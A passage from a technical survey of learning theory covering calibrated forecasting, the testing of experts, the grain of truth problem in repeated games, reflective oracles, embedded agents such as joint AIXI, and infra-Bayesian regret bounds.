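Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may be random. The forecaster then knows the probability of rain each day and announces the nearest available number. Rounding adds at most $\tfrac{1}{2N}$ to the error. Chance adds at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$ in expectation, which is also at most $\tfrac{1}{2N}$ after $N^3$ days. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a reply that keeps the expected error at or below $1/N$.

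By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, if one player in a finite game with random strategies has a good enough reply to each strategy of the other, then that player also has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them. The forecaster can therefore guarantee an expected error of at most 0.1 after 1,000 days, or 0.01 after a million, without knowing anything about the weather. The proof does not construct the strategy, though others have constructed one. The guaranteed error falls like $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ is the number of days, and Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant proved in 2021 that no method can guarantee a rate faster than about $T^{-0.472}$.

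A single bet shows why randomising helps. Suppose a sceptic bets one unit on rain if the forecast $p$ is below 1/2 and one unit against rain otherwise, at the odds that $p$ implies. A bet on rain wins $1-p$ if it rains and loses $p$ if it does not. An adversary who sees the forecast can always choose the weather so that the sceptic wins at least 1/2. But if the forecaster announces 0.499 or 0.501 with equal probability, the sceptic's expected gain is only 0.001, whether or not it rains. The forecaster can keep the total expected gain finite by shrinking the gap between the two forecasts fast enough from day to day.

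Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer extended this idea to show that randomised forecasts can pass any countable set of well-behaved statistical tests. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, proved that the gap between possible forecasts must shrink for the calibration error to vanish. If the possible forecasts always stay at least Δ apart, an adversary who knows the probability of each forecast, but not which one will be drawn, can make the calibration error reach about Δ/4 infinitely often. The adversary makes it dry whenever the forecaster is more likely than not to announce a number above 1/2, and wet otherwise. So on Hart's grid, whose points are $1/N$ apart, no strategy can keep the error permanently below about $\tfrac{1}{4N}$.

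Without the sharp threshold at 1/2, the forecaster would not need to randomise. If the size of the sceptic's bet varies continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can announce a number at which the bet is zero, if one exists. Otherwise, the sceptic bets on rain at every forecast or against it at every forecast, and a forecast of 1 or 0 respectively prevents any gain. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) cites Foster and Hart's related result that deterministic forecasters can achieve smooth calibration, which groups days by similar forecasts without sharp boundaries. On 010101…, this criterion pools Laplace's forecasts of exactly 1/2 with those just below it, so the errors cancel. The 2022 paper instead lets the forecaster announce two nearby numbers and scores only the better one, which also makes randomisation unnecessary.

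Foster and Vohra's guarantee covers tests that group days by their forecasts. A test that selects days in another way can still show that a randomising forecaster is miscalibrated, even if no adversary watches the forecasts. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) describes a probabilistic algorithm that, with probability close to one, generates a sequence with a subsequence on which a broad class of computable randomised forecasters all fail to be calibrated.

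### Testing experts

Hart's forecaster passes a calibration test without knowing anything about the weather, so the test cannot show whether an expert knows the source. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that the same is true of any test that ends after a fixed number of steps and is likely to pass an expert who knows the source. An expert who announces the true source is likely to pass whatever that source is, so by the same minimax argument, some random way of choosing what to announce is likely to pass on every sequence. Economists call a test that can be passed this way manipulable.

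Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg used Baire category to avoid this in 2006. In their test, the expert announces a complete source μ before any data arrive. Every source gives probability one to some meagre set, so the tester chooses such a set for each μ and fails the expert if the data fall outside it. An expert who announces the true source therefore passes with probability one. An expert who announces a fixed μ without knowing the truth passes with probability zero under a generic source, because generic sources give any particular meagre set probability zero. Dekel and Feinberg also proved that the tester can choose the sets so that an expert who picks μ at random fails on uncountably many sequences, however the expert randomizes.

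If μ gives every string positive probability, no finite amount of data can settle whether the expert has passed the test, because every string has continuations in both the chosen meagre set and its complement. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2008 that tests that reject experts on finite data can also be manipulated if they use only the forecasts up to the time of rejection. To reject an ignorant expert in finite time, a tester must therefore also examine the expert's forecasts for later steps.

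## Environments that contain opponents

An opponent in a game, unlike the adversaries of the previous section, has its own goals. It may also be learning about the agent while the agent learns about it. To the agent, the rules of the game and the other players' policies form a single environment. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) call this the agent's subjective environment in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. If this environment belongs to the agent's class, the earlier theorems apply unchanged.

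AIXI's class contains the true environment if the game and the opponents are computable, but not if an opponent is another AIXI. The class contains only lower semicomputable environments, and AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than that. Two AIXIs therefore lie outside each other's class, so neither has a grain of truth, and the proof that an agent learns the value of its own policy no longer applies. Simply enlarging the class doesn't help, because a Bayesian agent is usually harder to compute than the environments it considers and so tends to lie outside the larger class too.

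The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class. Small classes with this property are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each believes the other follows one of the policies $g_0, g_1, \dots, g_\infty$, where $g_t$ cooperates until step $t$ or until someone defects, and defects from then on. A best reply is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect first. This reply is also one of these policies.

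Adding "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, to the class breaks this property. An agent that expects a defection may defect first, find that it was facing tit for tat, and go back to cooperating, which no policy in the enlarged class does.

### From a grain of truth to equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each player's value is within ε of what a best response would achieve.

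Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. The players repeat one game forever, see each other's actions, know their own payoffs and follow the best policy given their beliefs. The true distribution of play must be absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs. A grain of truth, meaning positive prior weight on the opponents' actual policies, is enough to ensure this. Then, for every ε > 0, with probability one there is a time after which the probabilities of future play are close to those of some ε-Nash equilibrium.

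The proof relies largely on the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Each player's predictions merge strongly with the truth, so each eventually chooses a best reply to nearly correct predictions. A player may still be wrong about how the others would answer a move that nobody makes, so the result concerns the course of play and not the policies themselves. Leike and colleagues wrote that all players must also know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the result does not require this.

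### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

Suppose both players are deterministic and each learns to predict the other. Player 1 will show the side it expects from player 2, and player 2 will show the opposite of what it expects from player 1. In every round, one of them must be wrong. Both can predict well only if they randomise, but a Bayesian player never needs to, because it always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

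John Nachbar turned this tension into an impossibility theorem in papers of 1997 and 2005. It covers repeated games like matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and a player who knows the opponent's move can get more than any fixed action guarantees. As Wyeth and colleagues state it, no class of policies has all of these properties:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
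- **Caution and symmetry:** the class remains closed under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- **Purity:** for some ε > 0, every randomised policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class that only takes actions to which the randomised policy gives probability above ε.
- **Consistency:** each player always has an ε-best response in the class.

Matching pennies shows how learning to predict an opponent can conflict with playing a near-best response. Suppose player 1 wins when the pennies match, and let π be its policy and π′ the deterministic counterpart of π. By symmetry, player 2 may be using the policy that always shows the opposite of π′'s choice. If player 1 learns to predict this opponent, it could win nearly every round. But π makes the same choice as π′ with probability above ε, and loses whenever it does, so it falls more than ε short of a best response.

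Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave another impossibility result in 2001, in which a continuous random draw slightly changes the payoffs. Suppose player 1 gets 0.99 instead of 1 for matching on heads. If it cares only about the current round, it randomises only when its probability that player 2 will show heads is exactly 1/1.99, or about 0.5025. Under the random draw, such an exact tie has probability zero, so the players do not randomise. With probability one, they fail to learn to predict each other and do not converge to a Nash equilibrium.

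### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem with a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. It answers queries about programs that can flip coins and consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a rational number $p$. The oracle must answer 1 if $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability greater than $p$, and 0 if $T$ outputs 0 on $x$ with probability greater than $1-p$. In all other cases it may answer either way, or at random.

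The oracle's freedom to randomise on borderline queries prevents a contradiction. For example, a program could query the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which makes the query borderline and allows the oracle to randomise. If the threshold in the query is 1/3 instead, the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 2/3.

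The oracle also handles programs that run forever without answering. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2, the oracle can assign that 0.2 to either output or split it between them. A binary search over $p$ then gives a definite probability, so every program yields a proper measure. Listing all programs therefore lists every environment that is computable with the oracle, which includes every computable environment.

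A Bayesian mixture over the class belongs to the class, and so does an optimal policy for the mixture. To choose between two actions with values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$, the agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. For values of 0.6 and 0.4, the probability is 0.6 and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal. The difficulty with ties that affects computations of AIXI therefore disappears. An environment that contains other Bayesian agents of the same kind is in the class, so each agent has a grain of truth about the others.

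Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their program builds tables of approximate answers to the first $k$ queries. It checks each table by running the programs in those queries for $k$ steps, extends a table that passes, and backtracks if no extension does. Since every table has only finitely many extensions, the program revises its table for each $k$ only finitely often. The oracle cannot decide in general whether programs halt. If it could, a program could compute the oracle's answer about itself rather than querying it, and then reliably do the opposite.

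Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class violates purity. It contains a policy that, at step $t$, queries the oracle for the action of the $t$-th program on a list and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so at the corresponding step it takes an action that the first policy gives probability zero. In matching pennies, the oracle can also complete the programs in the mixture so that both actions have exactly equal value, which makes the players willing to randomise.

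The answer to Foster and Young is weaker. The class is countable, and payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution are incomputable with probability one. The solution therefore applies to computable payoffs and excludes almost all of the perturbed games in their theorem.

### Known and unknown games

The 2016 paper claimed that reflective oracles satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but Wyeth and colleagues were the first to prove it. They constructed a policy ζ that belongs to the class and dominates every policy in it. A player who uses ζ to predict each opponent therefore has a grain of truth. In any computable repeated game, Bayesian players with these beliefs converge to approximate equilibrium play. In matching pennies with heavy discounting, they end up showing heads about half the time, although their decision rule does not require them to randomise.

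If the players don't know the game, Bayesian agents can fail even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues again use matching pennies. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins the rest. Each has a dogmatic prior that makes it expect zero reward forever if it changes its policy. Both predict their own rewards correctly and neither ever deviates, although either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern.

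Thompson sampling avoids this failure because it explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in mean. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players use such policies, computable with the oracle, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a given player's policy is an ε-best response tends to 1. This follows because each player's subjective environment is in the class, so the player's expected shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero. For example, if the expected shortfall is below 0.001, the shortfall exceeds 0.1 with probability at most 1%. With a limit-computable oracle, the players' policies are also limit computable, and they succeed in every computable game. The game need not consist of repeated rounds, and the players need not know at first that they have opponents.

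As with all asymptotic optimality, an early mistake may do permanent harm. The players may also respond badly in situations they never encounter. Wyeth and colleagues also assume that all players use the same oracle. They consider this assumption critical and hard to justify for people, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict their own actions

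AIXI treats its actions as given and predicts only percepts. An agent that is part of the world it models might instead predict the whole history, including its own actions. The obvious way to build such an agent is to apply the universal mixture $M$ to the joint sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this agent joint AIXI and analyse it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

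They found that it may fail in one of the simplest environments, where each percept copies the preceding action. For some sequence of actions, $M$'s probability for the correct percept does not converge to 1. The ordinary AIXI mixture has no such problem, because it gives this environment positive weight whatever the actions are.

The difference arises because, in joint AIXI, actions change the weights. Take a mixture of two hypotheses with equal weights. Hypothesis A holds that actions are fair coin flips and percepts copy them. Hypothesis B holds that the action is always 1 and percepts are fair coin flips. If the agent always takes action 1, and the percept is therefore always 1, each hypothesis gives every action–percept pair probability 1/2, so their weights stay equal. After each action, B temporarily has twice the weight of A because it predicted the action better. The mixture gives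 the correct percept probability

$$\tfrac13\cdot 1 + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac23,$$

and it never improves. If the actions didn't affect the weights, A's weight would tend to 1. $M$ does learn this particular sequence, since it includes a hypothesis that everything is a 1. Defeating $M$ takes an incomputable sequence of actions.

Normalising $M$ prevents the failure in deterministic computable environments. Whether it also does so when percepts are random is an open problem. Wyeth and Hutter choose the actions adversarially because joint AIXI's policy lies outside its own class. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever take actions that cause the failure.

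*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to include the agent's own policy in the class. Its agents consider hypotheses about whole universes that contain the agent, so an agent's own action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. If the agent believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability $c$, cooperating has an expected reward of $0.6c$ and defecting has $0.2c + (1-c)$. Cooperation is therefore better when $c$ exceeds about 0.71, even though both players defect in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

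The paper proves that such agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. This guarantee differs from convergence to a Nash equilibrium because those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent does not take.

### Why bounds for fixed sequences do not transfer

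The regret bounds of the previous section hold against an adversary who sees every forecast. They compare the learner with alternatives on the sequence that actually occurred. This is a demanding test when the learner's choices do not affect the data, but an opponent who reacts to actions would have behaved differently towards a different policy.

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each step. Both give a reward of 0.5 up to and including the first press of the left button. After that, the opponent pays 0.1 for the left button and nothing for the right one, forever. An agent that always presses the left button earns $0.5 + 0.1(m-1)$ in $m$ steps. Judged by the rewards on offer at each step, it did as well as possible, so its ordinary regret is zero. But always pressing the right button would have earned $0.5m$. Compared with that policy, the agent's regret is

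$$0.5m - 0.5 - 0.1(m-1) = 0.4(m-1),$$

or 399.6 after 1,000 steps.

No learning rule can avoid such losses, for the same reason as with traps. If a second opponent punishes the right button instead of the left, any rule has expected regret of at least $0.2(m-1)$ against one of the two.

Algorithms for adversarial bandits, in which the learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only its reward, therefore aim for a weaker goal. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes this goal as choosing actions so that switching to any fixed alternative in individual rounds would not have been consistently better. This ignores how a switch affects later rounds, and that effect accounts for the entire loss in the example.

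### Guarantees against a set of environments

Infra-Bayesianism replaces the single true environment with a set of possibilities, and the agent aims for the best result it can guarantee. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it in a series of online posts starting in August 2020. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites these posts as its starting point. A hypothesis Φ assigns to each action $a$ a convex set $\Phi(a)$ of probability distributions over outcomes. The hypothesis is true if the environment always picks its distribution from the set for the chosen action. The environment may pick differently each time and react to everything that has happened before.

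For example, suppose one hypothesis is that the first button gives a reward with probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and the second with probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The second button has the better worst case, so the hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.5 per step. Several hypotheses can be true at once. If the class also contains the true hypothesis that the first button gives a reward with probability at least 0.8, a learner with low regret on every hypothesis will average nearly 0.8 or more in the long run. The class only has to contain some useful true constraint on the environment, a much weaker assumption than realizability.

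Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret after $N$ rounds relative to the guaranteed reward:

$$\max_{\theta}\Big( N \max_a \min_{\mu\in\Phi(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^N r_t\Big]\Big),$$

where θ ranges over all environments that satisfy Φ. Their learner forecasts outcomes with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stray outside its sets. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. Since the total wealth never changes, no bettor can go on profiting forever. For a finite class of $K$ hypotheses, the total squared Hellinger distance of the forecasts from a true hypothesis's sets is at most $\ln(2K/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this is about 12.2. As in Solomonoff's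 bound, the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of equally weighted hypotheses.

Their most concrete result concerns robust Markov decision processes with $S$ states and $A$ actions, both finite. The agent plays $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, all of which begin in the same state. For each step, state and action there is a fixed but unknown set of distributions over the next state and reward, and the opponent may pick from it in any way. Appel and Kosoy also assume that the opponent has some permitted way of behaving that keeps the expected reward for the rest of an episode at or below 1, from every state and whatever the agent does. Under these assumptions, some algorithm has regret of at most

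$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{H^2 S^3 A N}\big),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Playing 100 times as many episodes therefore reduces the bound on average regret per episode by a factor of about 10. The best earlier bound grew like $N^{2/3}$, which gives a factor of only about 4.6, though it did not need the assumption about total reward. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one could also achieve regret that grows like $\sqrt N$.

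The value of such a guarantee depends on what the hypotheses can describe. In the two-button example, a hypothesis that assigns one set to each button must allow for the rewards after punishment. The left button then guarantees 0.1 and the right one nothing, so an agent that always presses left meets the guarantee while earning 0.4 less per step than it could. If the game restarts after every $H$ presses, a hypothesis with two states can record whether the agent has pressed the left button in the current episode. The guaranteed reward is then 0.5 per step, and after rescaling the rewards to fit the assumption, the theorem implies that the agent's average reward approaches it. This works because the restarts limit the damage from any mistake to a single episode.
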